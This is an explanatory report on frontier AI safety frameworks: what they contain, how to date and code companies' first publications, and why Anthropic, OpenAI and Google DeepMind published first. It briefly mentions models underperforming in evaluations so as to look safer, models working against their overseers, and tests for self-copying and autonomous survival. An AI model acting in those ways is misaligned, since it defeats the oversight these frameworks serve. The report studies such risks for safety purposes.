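# Which AI developers published frontier safety frameworks, when, and why others did not, 2023 to 2026

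## What a frontier AI safety framework is

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models, what levels of risk it will not accept, and what it will do as a model approaches those levels. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. "Severe" refers to harm on the scale of a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack, so most frameworks don't cover everyday faults such as biased or wrong answers. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and the coding start-up Magic calls its own an AGI Readiness Policy.

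METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. The first company published one in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. California law now requires the largest developers to publish them.

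### The parts of a framework

A frontier AI safety framework centres on a conditional promise that if a model proves capable of a certain dangerous thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed twelve frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI, describes the ideal form of this promise as a pair of measurable indicators, one for how dangerous the model has become and one for how well the protections work. When the danger indicator crosses a set threshold, the protections must meet a matching standard, and if they cannot, the developer should pause.

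A company making such a promise first has to choose its **risk areas**. METR found that the most common were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The lists vary a good deal. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, tracks only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that works against the aims of the people in charge of it. Cohere, a Canadian firm that sells models to businesses, lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

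For each risk area, the company then sets one or more **capability thresholds**, the points at which a model could do enough harm that existing protections would no longer suffice. **Evaluations** test how close a model is to a threshold. A model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is, so some companies commit to "full elicitation", a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance.

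When a model comes near a threshold, the developer applies two kinds of **safeguard**. Security measures protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them has the model without any of the developer's controls. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, through means such as refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account monitoring. Companies may also state **stopping conditions**, under which they would hold back a release or halt development altogether. The **governance** part covers who makes decisions, who checks them and how the company will revise the document. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies to adapt, with further headings for incident response, record keeping and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

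Real frameworks do not all have all of these parts. METR's tally from December 2025 covers the twelve it knew of:

| Part | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
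| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the document | 12 |

Only six of the twelve companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had them only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for development, and Cohere had none for either.

### A worked case: biological weapons

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, High and Critical. It dates from April 2025 and was still current in June 2026.

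A model reaches High if it gives a "novice", someone with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. If the company instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous one without any single increase looking large.

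Suppose OpenAI has a new model in training and wants to know where it stands.

1. Staff start from a threat model, an account of how someone could actually get from a conversation with the model to a weapon. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves it.
2. Evaluators test the model against that account. They might have biologists write questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts, or run an "uplift trial", in which novices attempt relevant tasks with and without the model. Anthropic used trials of this kind on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
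3. If the model falls short of High, the biological threshold does not stand in the way of release. A near miss is still informative: OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before mitigations, was close to giving novices meaningful help.
4. If the model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also have suitable security controls during development.
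5. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. Critical means that the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that it could, once connected to laboratory tools, carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human help.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is the weak point. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no comparable number for how small the remaining risk must be. The outcome therefore depends on who makes the judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

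Another company could test the same model and reach a different result, because companies use the same risk labels with different thresholds. Microsoft's High level, as quoted by METR, applies to a model that gives meaningful help to someone with a science or engineering education pursuing a known threat, or to a PhD-level expert pursuing a new one. OpenAI classifies the expert case as Critical, at least when the new threat is highly dangerous.

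The steps above also assume that the developer keeps the model on its own servers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out in December 2025 that users can easily remove the guardrails from such a model, and that the developer cannot take it back after release. When deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer therefore has to address much of the risk that it could otherwise manage later through monitoring and account bans.

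Developers and legislators also need a way to identify the models that warrant this work. One common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Legislators use it as a rough proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. For example, an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the targets of the state's frontier AI law as developers with extraordinary computing power and annual revenue above $500 million.

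### Principles, model cards and usage policies

The press often uses "framework" for other safety documents too, including AI principles, which are statements of values. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, an explainer from September 2026, credits Alibaba's Qwen team with an "AI-governance framework" whose principles include reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. That list doesn't include what Alibaba would do with a model that helped a novice make a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute accordingly recorded no published framework for Alibaba Cloud in its 2026 index. Google has both kinds of document, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to the company's AI Principles as a separate document that the framework is consistent with.

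A model card (or system card) describes one model, usually at release, and often reports test results. A framework applies to the company and should exist before the results come in. California law makes a similar distinction. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, with items such as its release date and intended uses, while large developers must also post an "enterprise-level" framework. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings appear in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, examined 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found a published safety result tied to a specific model for 31 of them. Counts of one kind of disclosure are weak evidence about the other, because a company could publish test results for every model and still have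 no framework.

A developer uses a frontier AI safety framework to set rules for itself, and these rules become stricter as the model improves. A usage policy instead governs customers. It may forbid them to ask for weapon designs, for example, whether or not the model could supply a working one.

### What a publication date can and cannot show

Most of what outsiders would like to know about safety work inside AI companies is private, but anyone can check when a company published its first framework. Researchers can compare these dates across firms as different as Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company. They can also compare them with the dates of summits and laws to see whether companies published when governments pressed them.

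The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* counted twelve companies that had published frameworks. The December 2025 edition also counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six companies that had made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework. The index listed documents from IBM and Samsung separately as borderline cases.

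DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a widely used family of open-weight models, was the thirteenth company to publish a framework. In December 2026 it released a summary of its policy on systemic risk, which sets stricter conditions for publishing the weights of more capable models (IT之家, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*). At least thirteen companies had therefore published frameworks by late 2026. There may be more, because the Future of Life Institute, which checked again in June 2026, covers only nine large companies, and a smaller firm could have published during the year without appearing on either list. There are more documents than companies, since Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for California's law (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025).

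A framework's publication date doesn't indicate its quality, which varies widely. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for an industry this young, but they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion. The industry's youth therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Much of the rest is due to wording. Companies often write that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they kept their word.

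It is harder still to establish whether a company obeys its framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented", based on the companies' own survey answers. It listed OpenAI's as in progress and the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. However, in its 2026 index the institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and a company can comply with a framework like that without giving up very much. The index's panel graded xAI's framework D and gave D- to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no framework.

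Developers can also change a framework's contents, but this does not change its date of first publication. The institute judged that by mid-2026 four early publishers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached the limits the companies had set.

The absence of a published framework is poor evidence that a company does no testing. In September 2025, more than a year before DeepSeek published its policy, the South China Morning Post reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* that the company had already run internal evaluations for such risks. The report relied on a single anonymous source, and outsiders cannot check private tests.

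## How to record publication as a dated event

An average of publication dates leaves out the developers that have waited longest, those that have not published. Event-history analysis, also known as survival analysis, includes them too. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study, and economists use it to study how long people stay unemployed. It also works for the time an AI developer takes to publish its first framework.

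### Events, risk sets and exits

The **event** is the publication of a developer's first framework. Each developer can have only one, so revisions don't count. The **clock** starts on the day from which the analyst measures the wait. The **risk set** contains the developers that could publish a first framework at a given time and have not yet done so. (The word "risk" comes from medicine and has nothing to do with dangerous models.)

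Most developers leave the risk set by publishing. A developer is **censored** if observation ends before it publishes, so the analyst knows only that its wait is longer than the time observed. DeepSeek, for example, would be censored in a dataset that closed on 30 November 2026, three days before it published. A developer makes a **competing exit** if it stops building frontier models, as Inflection AI may have done. It then has little reason to publish, whereas a censored developer may still do so.

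The hazard in a given period is the share of the risk set that publishes:

h = d / n

Here n is the number of developers in the risk set when the period begins, and d is the number that publish during it. The survival estimate S(t) is the estimated share of developers that still have no framework after period t. It is the product of the shares that held out in each period so far:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

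Suppose that ten invented firms start on the same day and an analyst follows them for two years.

| Half-year | In the risk set (n) | Publish (d) | Hazard | S(t) | Other changes at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 80% | None |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 60% | One firm stops building frontier models |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 48% | None |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 36% | Observation ends with three firms still waiting |

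The number of publications falls from two per half-year to one because fewer firms were left to publish. The hazard shows no such decline, so the fall is not evidence of lost interest. The six publishers waited 2.2 half-years on average, counting each as publishing at the end of its period. That average is misleading because it leaves out three firms that had already waited four half-years.

The exit needs separate treatment. An S(t) of 36% seems to imply that 64% of the firms published, when in fact six out of ten did. The formula overshoots because it treats the firm that left as if it might have published later at the same rate as the rest. To correct for this, the analyst multiplies each period's hazard by the share of the original firms still in the risk set when the period began, and adds up the results:

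(1.0 × 20%) + (0.8 × 25%) + (0.5 × 20%) + (0.4 × 25%) = 60%

The full result is then 60% published, 10% exited and 30% still waiting.

With so few firms, a single coding decision can change the result substantially. Suppose one of the two publications in the second half-year was only a short summary. If the analyst doesn't count it and the firm publishes nothing more, the final S(t) rises from 36% to 47%. The real dataset is not much larger, with about twenty signatories and a handful of other developers, so analysts need to settle the rules for doubtful documents before they calculate a hazard.

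### Which documents count, and from what date

Counting only final texts would make xAI's publication date six months later and would delay OpenAI's by even more. xAI's first document was a draft. METR's March 2025 report links to a file of it dated 20 February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute dates the final version to 20 August. OpenAI released its first Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and released version 2 on 15 April 2025.

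It is better to count a draft from the day it appears and to record that it was a draft. The argument for waiting for the final text is that a draft commits the company to very little. xAI's draft, for example, described thresholds and procedures that "could be used". But a final text isn't always firmer. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's final version dropped specific capability thresholds that the draft contained.

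**Revisions.** Developers often replace their frameworks, so the current version's date may be much later than the date of first publication. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, starting with version 1.0 in September 2023. The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice, using versions dated between April and September 2025. If an analyst mistook those dates for first publication dates, all five companies would appear to have missed the Paris deadline of 10 February 2025, including Anthropic, which had published first.

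A company can also replace a file without changing its web address. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) is now marked "Applicable from August 2025", but METR had linked to the same address in a March report. That report is better evidence of when Nvidia first published, although it shows only that Nvidia had done so by March.

DeepSeek called its December 2026 document a policy summary. The document gives only the month, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) dates its release to 3 December. Counting only full policies would make DeepSeek a non-publisher, which seems too strict because the summary explains how the company assesses severe risks and what it does about them. A summary that merely mentions an internal policy should not count, because outsiders could not learn from it what the developer had promised.

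**Accounts of existing practice.** METR lists IBM's and Samsung's documents separately. IBM's summarises its existing AI governance, and Samsung's covers AI that runs on its devices. METR counts Nvidia as a publisher, even though its document also describes an existing risk process and how the company would apply it to frontier models. The difference is that Nvidia's document covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, while METR objects that IBM's isn't a framework for managing severe risks. A practice document should therefore count if it explains how the developer will handle severe risks from its models, whether or not the process is new.

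This rule is fairly lenient. METR found no capability thresholds in the documents from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, so a strict analyst could exclude all three, reducing METR's twelve publishers to nine. The lenient rule keeps the results comparable with METR's lists, provided the analyst also records which parts are missing.

A compliance document counts as the publication event only if the developer had not already published a framework. Anthropic announced its separate compliance framework for California's law, SB 53, on 19 December 2025, but this doesn't change Anthropic's date because it had published its first framework more than two years earlier. SB 53 requires the document to explain how the developer assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, so it should meet the definition of a framework. The analyst should record that a statute required it, because publishing under threat of a fine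 is weaker evidence that a developer was willing to publish.

**Documents filed with a regulator.** European rules allow a developer to have a framework that the public cannot read. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. As METR quotes it, Code signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A signatory could therefore meet its obligations to the regulator for years without publishing its framework. The filing deserves its own entry because it shows that the company was able to write a framework, even though it had not published one.

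### Three starting points

The simplest method is to count months from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework. Every developer then has the same starting point, so publication dates are easy to compare with the dates of summits and laws. But the count includes months in which a developer had no model that would have needed a framework.

A second way to measure time to publication is to count from the date a company signed the Seoul commitments. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* reproduces the promise to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the coming summit in France. Counting from signing is the right way to test whether companies kept that promise. It gives no start date for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed, and a negative wait for companies that published before signing. According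 to METR's August 2024 report, three of the sixteen original signatories already had detailed policies, so only thirteen were in the risk set on the day of the announcement.

It is harder to date when the four later companies signed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024, and its update log records the additional organisations on 7 February 2025. That is only the latest date they could have signed, and they could have done so months earlier. The original signatories had 265 days before the Paris deadline, while a company that joined on the day of the update would have had three.

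The third clock starts when a developer releases a model comparable to those of companies that already have frameworks. This is fairer to latecomers, but it requires a definition of "comparable". Nvidia's status, for example, depends on that definition. Simkin and colleagues wrote that the company had no frontier models under development, defining a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. By that standard, almost every developer would be outside the risk set almost all the time. Yet Nvidia builds large language models, and METR cites its August 2024 technical report on one of them, Nemotron-4 340B.

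The choice of starting date can change a developer's measured wait by many months. Meta's figures below are upper limits because they use METR's March 2025 report as the latest possible date for Meta's first framework. Meta's model-based figure counts from the Llama 3 technical report of 23 July 2024.

| Developer | From September 2023 | From signing | From a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 months | Published 8 months before signing | Not applicable, as it published first |
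| Meta | About 18 months at most | About 10 months at most | About 8 months at most |
| DeepSeek | 39 months | Never signed | Depends on the model chosen |

An analyst can combine the clocks by measuring calendar time from September 2023 but adding each developer to the risk set only when it signs the Seoul commitments or releases a comparable model, whichever happens first. Statisticians call this delayed entry. Signing has to count because some signatories had no comparable model when they published, and a rule based on models alone would drop their frameworks. The analyst still needs the signing clock to judge whether developers kept the Seoul commitments.

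### Why the lists disagree

METR has kept the most useful public record of frameworks, but its lists are snapshots. A stored copy of METR's index from around March 2025 lists eleven publishers and includes Nvidia among seven signatories that had not yet published. The copy must predate mid-April, because it still lists OpenAI's framework as a beta. Yet METR's March 2025 report includes Nvidia among twelve publishers, and a copy of the index stored in December 2025 also lists Nvidia as a publisher.

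Most likely, either Nvidia published between the first stored copy of the index and the March report, or METR updated the index and the report at different times. Neither explanation supports a date later in 2025. The two stored copies alone place Nvidia's publication within a gap of about nine months, and the report narrows this to a few weeks at most if the index was up to date.

The stored copies no longer show when each company published its framework, because the date after the word "Published" is missing. Dates have to come from the documents themselves or from announcements made when they appeared. File names can help, though they vary in precision. Cohere's contains "february-2025". Amazon's ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which probably refers to edits on 7 and 9 February, just before the Paris deadline, but doesn't prove that the document was public by then.

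A second source with the same total doesn't add evidence if it took the total from the first. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also gives a count of twelve, as of May 2025, but that count comes from METR.

| Source | Published | Not published | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2024 | 3 | 13, by subtraction | The 16 original signatories |
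| METR index, around March 2025 | 11 | 7, including Nvidia | 20 signatories, with IBM and Samsung apart |
| METR report, March 2025 | 12, including Nvidia | No list | Developers with frameworks |
| METR index, December 2025 | 12 | 6 | 20 signatories, with IBM and Samsung apart |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | 6 signatories, plus Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples | Signatories that published |
| Future of Life Institute comparison | 5 | 3 | Eight large developers |

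Which companies a source covers matters as much as its totals. In both copies of METR's index, the publishers, the non-publishers and the two companies set apart add up to twenty, the number of Seoul signatories, so a developer that never signed cannot appear there as a non-publisher. An analyst who took the risk set from the index would leave out DeepSeek and Alibaba and could not tell whether signing made a difference. The Future of Life Institute includes both companies but omits Microsoft, Amazon and most of the smaller developers.

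A single organisation can also contradict itself, as the Future of Life Institute did on Z.ai, the Chinese developer that METR lists under its older name, Zhipu AI. The institute found no public framework from Z.ai in its comparison with the Code of Practice, but in its table on the Seoul commitments it marked the company's framework as published, with implementation in progress. Neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues found one. A statement that a framework exists should count as an event only if someone can produce the document.

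### The coding sheet

Eight fields are enough to apply these rules, and they keep the doubtful decisions visible so that another analyst can reverse them.

| Field | What to record | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First publication | The earliest day on which the public could read a framework | Count drafts and betas. If the day is uncertain, give the earliest and latest possible dates. |
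| 2. Evidence for the date | A dated document, announcement, file name or first listing | Prefer evidence from the time. Never take the date from a later version. |
| 3. Type of document | Full policy, draft, summary, account of existing practice or compliance document | Count it if it explains how the developer will assess and handle severe risks. Note any missing parts and the date of the first final text. |
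| 4. Reason for publication | Voluntary, Seoul commitments or statute | If several apply, record them all. |
| 5. Signing date | The day the company agreed to the Seoul commitments | Use a range for companies that joined later, and "none" for those that never signed. |
| 6. Comparable model | The model's name and release date | State what the model is comparable to, and repeat the analysis with another plausible choice. |
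| 7. Filing with a regulator | The regulator and date, if known | Do not count a filing as publication. |
| 8. Final status | Published, still waiting or exited, with a date | Record an exit only with evidence that the firm stopped building frontier models. |

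## The first three publishers, September 2023 to May 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls these three the first wave. No law required the companies to publish. Over the same months, the American and British governments also pressed Meta, Microsoft and Amazon on safety, and those companies responded without publishing a framework.

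### Where the idea came from

ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, developed the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano. The team became independent in December 2023 and renamed itself METR, according to its news page. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains the idea. It came out on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and thanked it for substantial advice.

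ARC Evals called a framework a "responsible scaling policy", with "scaling" meaning making models more capable. It wanted the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who favoured a moratorium would get a promise to stop once tests found dangerous capabilities, and those who thought the worry premature could accept the same promise because they expected the tests to find nothing and development to continue.

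Careful companies might slow down while careless ones carried on, so ARC Evals suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep going if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

ARC Evals also hoped that companies would work out practical details of testing that regulators could then use. Some readers worried that it was offering company promises in place of regulation, so in October 2023 it revised the post to make clear that this wasn't its intent.

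### The White House commitments of July 2023

Seven companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments, including promises to test whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

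The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company had to test a new model for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't have to decide in advance which result would make it stop. A framework is meant to fill that gap.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) labelled its first policy version 1.0 and put it into effect on the day of publication. The board had approved the policy and had to approve any changes, though Anthropic called it an early iteration and METR describes it as the pilot of the first such policy.

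The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

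Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights. It could deploy one only if leading experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it. If the company couldn't meet these standards in time, it had to pause training or delay deployment. Anthropic measured risk against search engines and textbooks, and it excluded other companies' language models from the comparison so that rivals couldn't weaken the standard.

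The timing of the tests mattered as much as the levels, since a model can become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic promised to test every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in technique. It also aimed to design the tests to show warning signs early, with a sixfold safety buffer. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should show warning signs at 100. A model that shows none at 99 units could grow to 396 before its next test, still below 600. This works only if the tests are accurate, and Anthropic said it didn't expect its first set to be comprehensive.

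Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in the policy but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It also allowed itself to relax the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with its own AI.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) gave the growing risk of catastrophe as its main reason for the policy. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because doing so would let them build more powerful models. It assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude.

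### The British request and the Bletchley submissions

Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In September its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which collects the policies, also links to one from Inflection.

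The request covered nine areas, most of them familiar from the White House commitments. One addition was "responsible capability scaling", which was close to ARC Evals' idea. Under it, companies would set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause. The government said that several companies were already doing this, but only Anthropic had published such a policy.

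The British request may have prompted Anthropic's policy, but the company's wording is ambiguous. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the government, Anthropic welcomed Britain's support for the idea, agreed that such policies were key to managing risk, and then wrote that "this motivated" it to publish its policy in September. "This" could mean either the British support or Anthropic's own view.

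The timing favours the second reading. Amodei (2023), Anthropic's chief executive, said in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months. If those months led up to publication, the work began around mid-June, before both the White House commitments and the British request. Government interest probably didn't start the project, though it may well have affected the wording or the date.

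The other companies' answers varied. Meta (2023) opened its section on responsible capability scaling with its "deep experience and commitment" in building AI responsibly, then cited a decade of work by its research group and its investment in a team for privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. This described the company's record, but the government had asked what level of capability would make Meta pause.

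OpenAI's answer was closer to a framework, but it doesn't count as publication because it only announced a future policy. OpenAI (2023) told the British government on 26 October that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It had set up a team to track catastrophic risks and to write what OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* called a Risk-Informed Development Policy.

Later events are the best evidence that Microsoft's and Amazon's answers to the British request for Bletchley were not frontier safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all answered ten months before METR's August 2024 report, but the report analysed only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all later wrote separate frameworks. Counting the Bletchley answers as frameworks would move Meta's publication date more than a year earlier and make it hard to distinguish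 the companies that set limits for themselves from those that described their safety work.

Critics were unimpressed at the time. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, compared the six companies' policies with 42 practices that the government had published the same day, and found that they fell short. MIRI, a research institute that is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, judged none of the policies close to adequate in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), though it thought some were importantly better than others. This criticism applied even to Anthropic, which had a framework.

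### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023, less than two months after telling Britain that it was on the way. In it, the company wrote that the study of catastrophic risks had fallen far short of what was needed. Axios's *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, giving much the same reason: "We really need to have science."

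It also presented the framework as one way of meeting its White House commitments and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. It acknowledged the responsible scaling policies that others had published, linking to ARC Evals' post. The idea had therefore spread from ARC Evals to a second company within three months, roughly as ARC Evals had hoped.

OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It planned to rate every model both without and with safeguards. OpenAI could deploy a model rated high without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its rating to medium. If the rating remained high, OpenAI could continue to develop the model but not deploy it. If the rating remained critical, OpenAI had to stop developing the model, except for work that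 made it safer.

The "beta" label was fair because the sample scorecard had "X%" in place of results and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. Some of the wording was also vague, and Pistillo cites the complaint that reasonable people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision about any model, with or without the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the board could reverse it.

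### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework four days before the Seoul commitments. It described the framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The framework used capability thresholds, called "Critical Capability Levels", as triggers. The company said the risks were beyond existing models and it wanted to prepare for them. It presented its work as part of the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", a term the British government had used.

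The three frameworks used the same basic mechanism with different settings:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 19 September 2023 | 18 December 2023 | 17 May 2024 |
| Status | Version 1.0, in force | Beta | Version 1.0, not yet fully implemented |
| Main risk areas | Misuse (such as CBRN and cyber), autonomy | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, biosecurity, cyber, AI research |
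| When to test again | After a 4x rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | After a rise of more than 2x, or a major advance in algorithms | After a 6x rise, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| If protections aren't ready | Pause training or delay deployment | No deployment above medium, no further development above high | Hold deployment or development, or add other protocols |

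### Why these companies went first

Government pressure alone does not explain why the first three companies published frameworks when others did not. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the same White House commitments and answered the same British request, but the documents they produced were not frameworks.

**Belief in the risk** has some support as an explanation. Amodei said that one of his co-founders had spent half their time on the policy for three months, and that he had spent 10–20% of his own. Together they spent about two working months, a lot for two of the company's most senior people to give to a document that nobody had demanded. However, these figures are Anthropic's own, and a company could publish without believing that the danger was near. All three set their main limits above what their current models could do, so the immediate commercial cost was small. ARC Evals had designed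 the idea to be acceptable to sceptics for the same reason.

Belief also can't explain why a company would publish its policy, because the company could have controlled its own models by adopting the same rules privately. Publishing makes more sense if it wanted to influence others. Anthropic said that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. At Bletchley, Amodei told governments that these policies should be a prototype for regulation, and that governments could take the best parts of each company's version.

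The best-supported explanation for why Anthropic published is therefore that it wanted to shape later rules. It may not have wanted weak ones, since ARC Evals expected outsiders to demand higher standards than companies had set for themselves. The evidence that OpenAI had the same motive is thinner, because OpenAI encouraged other companies to follow but did not offer its framework as a model for legislation.

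Reputation probably mattered to every company. In November 2023, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) observed that the big AI companies were now also competing to be seen as the most concerned about safety. But its examples included the White House commitments and the policies that six companies had sent to Britain. If those were enough to earn a good reputation, a company had little reason to go further and promise to pause.

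The people in charge are a better explanation of who went further. Amodei devised the safety levels himself and wrote several drafts from scratch, and Anthropic worked closely with ARC Evals. OpenAI had a team whose job was to write its policy. This explanation is hard to separate from belief, since people who worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to set up such teams. But having someone whose task was to finish the document helps explain how quickly both companies published.

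All three publishers also sold their leading models through an interface they controlled, which made their promises easier to keep. Anthropic warned that an ASL-3 model might be unable to pass its safety tests if the developer released the weights. A similar policy would have threatened Meta's practice of releasing its models openly. But Amazon, which sold access to its Titan models without releasing their weights, didn't publish a framework during this period either.

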